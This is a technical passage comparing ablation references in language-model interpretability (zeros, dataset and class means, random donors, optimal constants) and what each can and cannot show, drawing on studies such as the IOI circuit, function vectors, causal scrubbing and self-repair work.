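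Park and colleagues also had a practical objection to mean ablation. Unlike IOI sentences, solutions to mathematics problems follow no shared template. They differ in length, content and stage of reasoning, so tokens at the same position have no fixed role across solutions. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers used averages for each position to ablate five heads linked to reasoning and five heads from the original model's circuit. Ablating either group lowered the score on AMC, a school mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. They judged that this form of mean ablation did not distinguish the groups well enough.

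A good average is hard to find, but the pilot is weak evidence for using zero instead. Two groups may produce equal drops because they matter equally, and a reference that separates them more sharply may do so for the wrong reason. In the worked example, zero put A ahead of B only because of A's constant 4. Zeroing the reasoning heads also lowered the AMC score less than zeroing the heads from the original model did. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 in the first case and to 53.0 in the second.

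The other results are also hard to interpret. Zeroing heads from a circuit for trivia questions reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. This could mean that the heads perform a step every task needs, or that they supply a constant the model needs to produce usable text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 53.3.

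The defence holds for the claim Park and colleagues make, that removing the heads changes the score by a certain amount. It does not cover a claim that the heads carry out reasoning, because removing a constant could produce the same drop. Supporting that claim requires a second reference, even an imperfect one, that keeps the constant. If the drop remains with that reference, the missing constant can't be the whole explanation.

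Results from zero ablation often hold under mean ablation too. Li and Subramani compared the two methods across six tasks and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 in their main setting. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) zeroed the 1% of units that responded most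 to a grammatical rule and found a larger drop in performance than when they zeroed random units. The difference persisted when they used means.

In these three studies, zero ablation led to the same broad conclusion as mean ablation. In each, the researchers ablated groups of units they had already selected and tested whether the group mattered. Ranking components one by one is a harder test, and zero ablation performed worst on it in Li and Janson's comparison.

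## Dataset means and class means

When a researcher replaces an activation with a mean, the information left in the model depends on which inputs were averaged. For example, an attention head's mean output over indirect object identification (IOI) sentences differs from its mean over ordinary web text, and the two means leave different information in the model.

### Five kinds of average

Let a(x, i) be a component's activation at token i of input x, and let D be a set of inputs. A researcher can replace a(x, i) with any of these averages or a combination of them.

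| Kind of mean | Formula | What survives the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | average of a(x′, j) over all x′ in D and all tokens j | What the component writes on average at any token |
| Per position | average of a(x′, i) over all x′ in D | The above, plus anything that depends on the position |
| Per template | average of a(x′, i) over x′ in D with the same template as x | The above, plus anything the template fixes |
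| Counterfactual | average of a(π(x′), i) over all x′ in D, where π rewrites each input | What the rewritten inputs have in common |
| Per class | average of a(x′, i) over x′ in D with class c | Anything that depends on the class or position |

The researcher chooses what to delete by choosing what varies across D's sentences. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs a name. Averaging over sentences with different names deletes the information about which name the head outputs, but not that it outputs a name.

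If D is unbalanced, its mean keeps some of the majority's class part. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that when a fraction q of the averaged inputs share the current input's class, the dose of the mean averages 2q − 1 over pairs. If three quarters of the set are true statements, the average dose is +0.5 on true statements, which halves their signal, and −0.5 on false ones, which partly reverses theirs.

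D may also consist of general text with no examples of the task. If b is a neuron's average on general text, replacing the neuron's activation with b gives a dose of 2(m − b)/Δ. When b is close to zero, this is almost the same as zero ablation. If a paper reports "mean ablation" without naming the averaging set, readers therefore can't tell whether the constant that the task relies on stayed in place. Miller and colleagues include the size of the averaging set among the choices researchers have to make when scoring a circuit.

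### The averaging procedure in the IOI study

Wang and colleagues combined three of these averages by computing a separate mean for each position and template over counterfactual sentences.

1. They took 15 sentence templates and filled each with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the sentence has no single plausible completion.
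2. They drew names from a list of 100 and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every word was one token long, so all sentences from a template lined up token by token.
3. They ran GPT-2 small on these sentences and averaged each head's output separately for each position and template.
4. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced a head's output at a given position with the average for that position in the same template.

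The circuit consists of head-position pairs, and its 26 heads account for only 1.1% of all such pairs. For example, a duplicate token head belongs to the circuit only at the second "John". At other positions, its activation is replaced with the average, as it is for any head outside the circuit.

Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the signal that a name has occurred before is constant across these sentences and would remain in their average. Averaging over IOI sentences would have been simpler, but using sentences with three unrelated names removes this signal from the average.

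Another experiment in the study suggests how much this could matter. The S-inhibition heads pass on a name signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which identifies where that name first appeared. If the repeated name always first appears at the same place in a template, averaging over IOI sentences blurs the name signal but keeps the position signal. When Wang and colleagues randomised the name signal and kept the position signal, the logit difference fell only from 3.55 to 2.45, so the position signal alone preserved most of the behaviour. They patched in activations from individual sentences, so an average might behave somewhat differently.

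Wang and colleagues kept the templates separate because the same position can have a different grammatical role in each one. One template begins "Then, John and Mary went" and another begins "After John and Mary went". Counting the comma, the fifth token is "Mary" in the first and "went" in the second. An average over both would mix what a head does at a name with what it does at a verb. Inserting that average would disturb grammatical information they wanted to preserve, and the resulting drop in performance could look like evidence that the head identifies the indirect object.

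For ranking single components, the three-name distribution seems to have made little difference. When Li and Janson compared rankings on the IOI task, the ranking from the mean over three-name prompts scored 0.833 against the ranking from individual three-name prompts, while the ranking from the ordinary dataset mean scored 0.825. Scoring a circuit may be more sensitive to the choice, because the researcher replaces nearly every head at once and small amounts of surviving information could add up.

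### Averages that no input produces

An average may not resemble any of the activations that went into it. In the earlier worked example, B is 4 for one class and −4 for the other, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. Replacing B with this mean is harmless if the next layer only adds B to something else. But if the next layer responds to B's absolute value, 0 puts that layer in a state that no real input causes.

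Averages also tend to be short. For any set of vectors,

(length of the mean)² = average squared length − average squared distance from the mean

The vectors (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their mean is (3, 0), which has length 3. The more the activations differ, the shorter their mean. When this shorter mean replaces an activation, normalisation enlarges the contributions of the other components, though usually by less than after zeroing.

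A mean can also be a value that a unit rarely takes, and Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at such a value can drastically reduce performance. If most units in their image-recognition networks are off for most images, zero would be a common value, while the mean would be a weak response that few images cause. That could explain why setting units to their means hurt performance more than setting them to zero, even with a separate mean for each location in the image, but the study didn't test this explanation.

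A mean taken across all token positions can still be a better reference than zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a study of backup heads in GPT-2 small, averaged each head's activations over every token of 96 IOI prompts, mixing names, verbs and punctuation. The paper tested how well different methods rank heads. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.753 with this mean, 0.699 with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance, 0.691 with activations from random tokens, and 0.603 with zeros. The comparison did not include a separate mean for each position.

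### What own-class and opposite-class means test

If replacing a component's activation with the mean for the input's own class leaves the output the same, the differences between members of that class don't matter at that component. Replacing it with the opposite class's mean tests whether the component's class signal can switch the output.

The opposite-class mean reverses the class part and also deletes the instance part. The own-class mean can serve as a control because it deletes only the instance part. In the worked example, the opposite-class mean lowers the output by 5 for A and 8 for B, while the own-class mean lowers it by 1 and 0. The differences, 4 and 8, are exactly the drops from the matched counterfactual that flips the class and keeps everything else. In a non-linear model the subtraction is only approximate, but a large drop under the own-class mean is still a sign that an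 opposite-class result reflects more than the class.

Comparing own-class and opposite-class means can also miss class information. Suppose a component's activation is c × e, where the class c and an input detail e are each +1 or −1. A later layer that gets e from another component can recover the class perfectly. But if e is balanced within each class, the component's mean activation is 0 in both classes, so swapping one class mean for the other has no effect. A matched counterfactual that flips c and keeps e would reverse the activation's sign and reveal the class information.

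### Zeroing heads and inserting opposite-condition means

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, tested the same attention heads with zeros and with opposite-condition means. Their prompts contain 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A and a request to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The researchers measured the logit difference between the two words and how much it changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They call this change the count effect.

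They worked mainly with Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, and changed head outputs only at the last token. For each set of heads they ran two tests:

- **Removal:** They zeroed the heads on both kinds of prompt and measured how much of the count effect disappeared.
- **Recovery:** They gave the heads their average outputs from the other count and measured how closely the change in the output matched the count effect. They did this in both directions.

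Both scores equal 1 when the result is perfect and 0 when the intervention achieves nothing. The recovery score also falls if the patch overshoots. The researchers used a search procedure to look for sets of up to 12 heads that scored well on both tests, then evaluated the sets on separate batches of prompts.

| Order of the symbols | Count effect | Heads | Removal with zeros | Recovery, high-count mean in low-count prompts | Recovery, low-count mean in high-count prompts |
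|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.937 | 0.891 |
| Shuffled | 3.18 | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.813 | 0.833 |

Random heads from the same layers scored at most 0.069 on removal and 0.075 on recovery with high-count means.

Zeroing may look surprisingly reliable here, given how much a missing constant can matter. This is probably because the metric is the difference between results on low-count and high-count prompts. Zeroing a head removes its constant part from both, so in a linear model the change cancels in the subtraction. In the worked example, the average output is 10 for one class and −2 for the other, a difference of 12. Zeroing A reduces this difference by 4 and zeroing B reduces it by 8, so B ranks first, whereas zeroing on a single input ranked A first.

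Li and colleagues prove more generally that both interventions shift the count effect by the sum of the heads' direct contributions to it, up to an error from normalisation and other later processing. If that error is small, zeros and opposite-condition means must give similar scores.

The removal and recovery tests don't always select the same heads. Across the four orders, sets chosen by removal alone averaged 0.890 on removal and 0.645 on recovery, while sets chosen by recovery alone averaged 0.725 and 0.895. The removal-only sets shared 58% of their combined heads with the sets chosen on both tests, and the recovery-only sets shared 65%. A researcher who relied on one reference would have reported a different set of heads. Li and colleagues use both tests because zeroing can reduce the count effect simply by disrupting the model, and a patch can change the output even if other components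 would preserve the effect without the patched heads.

The results are limited evidence about averaging because, in the first three orders, every prompt with the same count is identical, and the "mean" is just the activation from one prompt. Only the shuffled order averages over different prompts, and its recovery scores are slightly below its removal score.

A second experiment does use varied text. The model reads 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answers whether more of them support one state than the other. Li and colleagues chose eight heads on prompts of this kind and tested them on new wording and new pairs of states. Removal was 0.734 and recovery was 0.766, so the two references again gave similar results. Zeroing these heads lowered accuracy by 15.2 percentage points from 77.2%. Eight heads chosen only on B-and-C prompts with yes-or-no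 answers had a removal of 0.428 and a recovery of 0.463, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by 8.2 points. Zeroing random heads lowered it by 0.8 points.

### Task averages and function vectors

A class can also be a task. Language models can infer a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", the model should answer "dirty". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged activations over prompts for each task to find the attention heads that convey which task the examples demonstrate.

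1. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answered correctly.
2. They made uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer followed a rule.
3. They ran an uninformative prompt, replaced one head's output at the last token with its average for the task, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
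4. They averaged the rise over prompts and tasks and ranked the heads by it.

This is denoising with a class mean as the reference. The prompts don't need to line up word by word, because the researchers patch only the last token, where the model always has to produce an answer.

Activations from a single prompt about "clean" could pass on the answer "dirty" along with the task. Averaging over prompts about many different words removes any particular answer, so a head whose average activation helps the model answer a new question must be supplying something the prompts share.

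GPT-J has 448 heads, of which Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the largest effects. They summed these heads' average outputs for a task and called the result a function vector. They tested it by adding it to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. For comparison, they added the average of the whole residual stream instead. The table gives accuracy over six tasks, on questions the model answers correctly when it sees ten proper examples.

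| Model and vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average of the whole stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", GPT-J produced the query word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

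These accuracy figures don't measure the effect of replacing an activation, because the researchers added the vector and left the heads' own outputs in place. Anything the ten heads output for every task is therefore added to the residual stream twice. The researchers did replace activations to identify the heads, and *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scored heads the same way on 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task.

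### Properties that travel with the class

A class mean contains everything the members of the class have in common, including anything the researcher did not have in mind. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors often encode which words are likely answers for the task, such as the names of capital cities. Inserting the averages also inserts this information, although it did not reproduce the vectors' effect on its own.

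The format of the prompts can dominate the average. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, built function vectors for seven concepts, including antonyms and past tenses, in four Llama and Qwen models. They presented each concept as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. A concept's function vector from open questions was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question.

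Opiełka and colleagues then added averaged antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The vector from English open questions raised this by 56 percentage points. The vector from French questions instead raised the probability of the start of French antonyms, and the one from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points. Each vector was an average for "antonym" but also carried information about the format of the prompts it came from.

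Averaging over several formats would remove some of this but would give a less natural value. Suppose all the vectors have equal length, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 within a question type and 0 between types. The average over many prompts of one type then has about 95% of the original length. The average over an equal mix of two types has about 67% of the original length and lies between the two clusters, where no single prompt's vector falls.

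Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. In each model, none of the top five heads they found was among the top five from patching with means. Vectors from the heads chosen by similarity raised "sweet" in all three formats, by 35 to 54 points. Patching from one format into another still selected the original function-vector heads, so those heads do drive the answers, but their average output is less abstract than the label "the antonym task" implies.

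The evidence study has a similar limit. Changing the number of Bs also changes where the Bs and Cs appear, so the averages for each count reflect differences in position too. Changing the order alone shifted the logit difference by 0.321 to 1.846 in four comparisons where Li and colleagues kept the counts fixed. They acknowledge that the design can't separate count from every positional feature.

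Class means also need accurate labels, and many natural texts have no agreed label. If 10% of the labels in a balanced set are wrong, the two class means of B in the worked example move from 4 and −4 to 3.2 and −3.2, and a swap looks weaker than it should. With more than two classes, no class has a single opposite, so the researcher has to choose which other class to insert.

### Comparisons with other references

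Few studies compare class means directly with other references. The clearest comparison comes from *In-Context Fixation* (2026), which examines how the labels in a prompt's examples can override the meaning of the words a model has to classify. Patching three of Pythia-1B's 16 layers with activations from each item's own paired prompt reproduced about 98% of the effect. Patching the same layers with an average over the other items reproduced 108.1%, an increase of 9.7 percentage points (p < 0.0001).

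A score above 100% means the average pushed the model further than the real paired prompts did, possibly because averaging removes item-specific details that sometimes weaken the effect. The bias is small here, and both references support the conclusion that these layers carry the effect. This bias could matter more when a researcher compares two components with similar scores.

In a separate rerun, Li and colleagues made a broader comparison, keeping each set of heads fixed and trying eight combinations of replacements. For removal they used zeros, the mean over both counts, or random donors from both counts. For recovery they used the opposite-count mean, a matched prompt, random donors with the opposite count, or Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. They report only the lowest scores, so the effect of each replacement is unclear. With shuffled symbols,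 the lowest removal score was 0.71 and the lowest recovery score was 0.68. The heads kept a substantial effect under every combination, but whether they met the strict 0.85 removal threshold that the researchers used when choosing heads would have depended on the combination.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared replacing units' activations with zeros and replacing them with the units' typical values on grammatical sentences. They used the same typical values for every sentence, so the replacement was an own-class mean for grammatical sentences and an opposite-class mean for ungrammatical ones. Ablating the selected units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units, so only about two points of the drop were specific to the selected units.

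In five of the language models, the drops under the class mean and under zero correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that average activations were close to zero in the five models, at around 0.0001 or less, but often not in GPT-2. The results in the five models therefore agree almost perfectly because the two references were almost the same value.

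## Random donor inputs and optimised constants

A class mean carries information about the current input's label. For a replacement that carries no information about the current input, a researcher can take an activation from an unrelated input or fit a single constant and use it for every input.

### Replacing an activation with one from a random input

Random resampling follows four steps:

1. Run the model on the current input x and record the output.
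2. Draw a donor x′ at random from the same dataset, without regard to x, and save the component's activation on x′.
3. Run the model on x again with the saved activation in place, and record how much the output changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new donors and average the changes.

The last step matters because results vary widely between donors. *The Hydra Effect* used 15 donors per prompt to ablate whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. On average, resampling removed almost all of a layer's direct contribution to the answer, but the effect varied a lot from donor to donor.

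In the earlier worked example, the components were A = 4 + 2c + e and B = 4c. On the input with c = e = 1, random donors lower the output by 3 on average for A and by 4 for B. With 15 separate donors for each component, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 1.2, which is larger than the true difference of 1, so the two components could easily come out in the wrong order. Using the same 15 donors for both components cuts the standard error to about 0.6, and averaging over many inputs reduces it further.

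Because sentences also differ in length, Li and Janson use only the opening tokens of a donor that is too long and add padding at the start of one that is too short. They then replace activations position by position, so a name in one sentence can line up with a verb in another.

### Why causal scrubbing uses random donors

In 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research made an influential case for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes a way to test an explanation of how a network works. The explanation must state which parts of the model compute which features, and which parts don't matter. The algorithm works backwards from the output, replacing activations wherever the explanation implies that another is interchangeable with the original. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

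Suppose a model takes three numbers and outputs whether the first or the second is greater than 3. In the explanation, one component checks the first number, another checks the second, a third combines the two checks, and a fourth is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm can replace the first checker's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3. It can replace the irrelevant component's activation with its value on any input.

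Only the irrelevant component gets an independent donor. The checker's donor must match the current input on the feature, so it is a random member of the input's class. If several irrelevant components feed into the same later component, they share one random donor, which preserves the usual correlations between them.

Redwood Research argues that the choice of reference should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim were that nothing uses a component's output, a researcher could replace that output with enormous numbers, but in practice this would wreck the model. The usual, weaker claim is that later layers may depend on the range of values the component produces, but not on which value goes with which input. A random donor preserves that range and breaks the link to the input.

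Replacing activations with zeros or means also changes the range. Redwood Research objects that these replacements put the model in unusual states, affect performance unpredictably and remove variation that the model may need. For example, when A is fixed at its mean, the layer that computes max(0, A − 4) outputs 0 on every input, whereas random donors preserve that layer's average output.

Resampling is a demanding test of the claim that a component doesn't matter, because the model has to perform well with any value the component might produce. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the model needed the right value or only that a wrong value disrupted its computation.

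### Deletion and spoofing

A donated activation is natural on its own, since the component produces it on some input, but the rest of the run still reflects the current input. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value. Changing one neuron's value therefore nearly always creates a combination that the model would not produce itself.

A replacement can do harm in two ways. **Deletion** removes information about the input that later steps would have used. **Spoofing** inserts information that is false or that conflicts with the rest of the run, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model in a state that corresponds to no input.

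To see the difference in size, suppose a classifier with two equally common classes depends entirely on one component and gives the right class a probability of 99%. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered probabilities are from the original ones.

- **Deletion:** Without the component's information, the model gives each class 50%, and the loss is 0.64.
- **Spoofing:** With an activation from the other class, the model gives the wrong class 99%, and the loss is 4.50.

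Half of all random donors come from the right class and do no harm, so resampling gives an average loss of 2.25, of which only 0.64 is due to missing information. Li and Janson use a similar example in which the model is completely certain, so the loss from a false activation is infinite.

The IOI task gives an example of conflicting information. Suppose the current sentence is about Alice and Bob, and a duplicate token head's activation is replaced with one from a sentence about Charlie and David. Later heads may then receive a signal that "Charlie" has occurred before, although the name is not in the current sentence.

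Spoofing can also make a component look essential when the model doesn't need it. In Khemais's two-component model, inserting a donor's value flipped the answer, but deleting the same component did not. A donor can show that a component is able to override the others even when replacing it with a neutral constant would show that the model works without it.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's activation with the constant that does the least damage. For a dataset D and a constant r, let

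gap(r) = average over x in D of L[M(x | do(a = r)), M(x)]

where L is a loss, usually KL divergence in their experiments. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of r that minimises gap(r)

The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the full model's predictions, not with the correct answers. A constant therefore does not lower the loss merely by making the model more accurate than it was.

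No other total ablation can have a smaller gap. Suppose another method draws its replacement r at random from any distribution, independently of x.

1. Whenever the method draws a particular value of r, the inputs still follow D, because the draw doesn't depend on x. The expected loss for that value is therefore gap(r).
2. The method's overall loss is the average of gap(r) over all its draws.
3. An average can't be lower than the smallest value in it, so the overall loss is at least gap(a*).

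The proof covers random resampling, which draws r from the component's usual values, and zeros and means, which use the same r every time. It does not cover matched counterfactuals, because step 1 fails when r depends on x.

Li and Janson conclude that any loss above gap(a*) comes from spoofing, since every total ablation removes the same information about x. For zero ablation, "spoofing" is a loose term, because part of the extra loss may come from removing a constant that later layers need, as with the register tokens, and not from a false signal about the input.

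No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Gradient descent may not reach the best constant, in which case the measured gap is larger than the true minimum. When they ablate a single component, they fit a separate constant for each token position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one shared constant for all later positions. Each attention head's constant replaces only the 64 numbers that the head produces, so it can't write to parts of the residual stream that the head can't reach.

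### Results on GPT-2 small

The table below gives the full results of Li and Janson's IOI comparison, including the ranking from optimal constants. Their matched counterfactuals replace the names in the prompt with distinct random names.

| Reference | Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | Average gap | Rank correlation with matched counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
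| Dataset mean | 33.0% | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 31.7% | 0.0412 | 0.833 |
| Random resampling | 17.7% | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 0.0296 | 1 |

By Li and Janson's definition, spoofing accounts for about 82% of the resampling gap for the median component. The optimal constant also gives the component ranking closest to the one from matched counterfactuals. This agreement favours the optimal constant only if matched counterfactuals are a good standard, and Li and Janson argue that these can cause spoofing too.

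The two references agree less on the size of the effects. The median component's gap is similar under both, but the average optimal gap is only about an eighth of the average counterfactual gap, so a minority of components must have much larger gaps under the counterfactual. For those components, the counterfactual may be giving the model misleading information, or the constant may be supplying something useful.

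The same pattern appears in circuits. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 connections and searched for small sets that preserve its predictions when every other connection carries a reference value. On the IOI task, the best 1,000-connection circuit under optimal constants had a loss 32% lower than the best under matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than the best under means and 88% lower than the best under random resampling.

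Li and Janson also used the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Its prompts all share one template, so donors match the current input much more closely. In a separate comparison of optimised circuits, resampling gave about ten times the loss of optimal constants on the IOI task (1.779 against 0.176) but only about twice the loss on Greater-Than (0.056 against 0.029). They attribute the high resampling losses on the IOI task to its mixture of templates.

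Earlier researchers had found circuits for both tasks by hand. Under optimal constants, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other references, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found one had losses 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because careful study of the model had already suggested that the hand-found circuit contained the important parts. But the gap would also shrink if the constants were making up for what each circuit lacked.

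Optimal constants can also replace the Gaussian noise in Meng and colleagues' denoising experiments. Li and Janson tested this in GPT-2 XL by replacing the subject's token vectors with a constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise.

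The optimised constants gave a sharper map than noise did, but part of the higher peak arises because Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each restored component to make the restored model as accurate as possible. This fitting can't explain why recovery in the middle layers was lower than with noise.

### What a fitted constant can supply

The proof shows that optimal ablation has the smallest gap, but not that the smallest gap measures what a component contributes. A constant can carry information about the dataset, even though it can't carry any about the current input.

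One such piece of information is the most common answer. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to the correct answer on every input, and a single component supplies that answer. If replacing the component's output with some constant can make the model's predicted probabilities match the class frequencies, the lowest possible loss after replacement is 0.69 when two classes are equally common and 0.33 when 90% of inputs belong to one class. The component therefore appears about half as important in the second dataset, although it supplies the answer on every input in both. If every input had the same answer, a constant could supply it and the loss would not increase at all.

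A constant can even specify which task the model performs. Todd and colleagues' function vectors, one fixed vector per task, did this for prompts without examples. In a dataset with only one task, a constant could therefore replace the heads that identify the task, and those heads would score as unimportant under optimal ablation. The dataset mean has the same limitation. A small gap therefore means that the component's variation across the dataset matters little, even if its constant output is essential.

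The optimal constant also doesn't have to resemble anything the component normally produces. An unusual value may do little harm but lead the model to its answer in an unusual way. Li and Janson accept that their method could bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping many spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are a reason to doubt this, since they are spare mechanisms for at least one task.

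Sometimes no neutral value exists. If every possible activation made the classifier in the earlier example 99% sure of one class or the other, the best constant would be right for half the inputs and badly wrong for the rest, giving an average loss of 2.25, the same as with random donors. Li and Janson acknowledge that spoofing can remain when a component always conveys strong and exact information.

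### Fitting many constants at once

The proof also holds when a researcher ablates many components and fits all their constants jointly. But joint fitting lets the constants' effects combine in more ways. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, so one constant for each amounts to 144 × 64 + 12 × 768 = 18,432 adjustable numbers. Tuning them resembles a limited form of fine-tuning, which could create the behaviour that the circuit is supposed to explain.

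On the Greater-Than task, an ending in the nineties is valid for almost any starting year, so optimised constants that favour high endings could match many of the full model's predictions even though they don't depend on the starting year. On the IOI task, the correct name changes from prompt to prompt, so a fixed answer is much less useful. Constants could still help by causing later heads to copy a name.

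Li and Janson limit this freedom by using one constant for each component, at every token position and for every ablated connection leaving it. A separate constant for each connection would have added many more parameters and might have expanded what the model could compute.

They also tested whether constants could make random circuits perform the tasks. On the IOI task, random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 under optimal constants, compared with 0.176 for an optimised circuit of similar size. On Greater-Than, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. To save computation, they fitted these constants on only 200 batches of data rather than the 10,000 of a full run. But a smaller check suggested that more training would not help the random circuits much.

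This is good evidence that constants can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary parts of the model, but weaker evidence about almost complete circuits, where a constant might stand in for one missing part. Random circuits are too far from working to test this case. Evaluating the same constants on a dataset with a different mix of answers would test more directly for default answers.

### Optimal constants in the MIB benchmark

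*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides an independent comparison. One part tests how well different methods find circuits. Fitting the constants together with the circuit took too much compute, so Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants first and then used them in edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of ablating each connection from gradients instead of running every patch separately.

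They built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measured how far each circuit's faithfulness was from 1. The score averages this distance over circuit sizes, so 0 is best. They scored every circuit with matched counterfactuals, whichever reference they had used to find it.

They also used a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For that model, the score measures how well the method separates connections inside the circuit from those outside it, and 1 is best.

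| Reference used to find the circuit | IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Means | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Matched counterfactuals | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| None (random circuit) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

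In the first three columns, matched counterfactuals did best and optimal constants were usually close to means. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactuals to do best, partly because the scoring used the same kind of reference. Counterfactuals don't have that advantage on the known circuit, where they did slightly worse than optimal constants and means, though this is only one model and the differences are small.

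The benchmark doesn't test optimal ablation in its strongest form, in which Li and Janson fit the constants and the circuit together. But it does suggest that fitted constants improve little on means when a researcher only wants to estimate the effects of single connections. Mueller and colleagues also found that the method takes too long on larger models, and the largest model for which they report a score has about half a billion parameters.

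### Self-repair

With the ablation methods discussed so far, the outputs of later components can change in response to the replacement. Sometimes these later components compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers did this in the IOI study.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing a component's total effect with its direct effect. The direct effect is the amount the component adds to the correct token's logit, excluding its influence on later components.

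self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit. If ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* measured compensation across 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally suppress the model's preferred answer, also suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model, trained without dropout, showed the same behaviour.

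Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation came from neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed, like the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. A few neurons produced much of this effect on any given prompt, but these neurons differed between prompts.

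Recent work suggests that this opposition is part of how many models normally work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in unablated models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. The pattern developed during pretraining, and the correction grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution.

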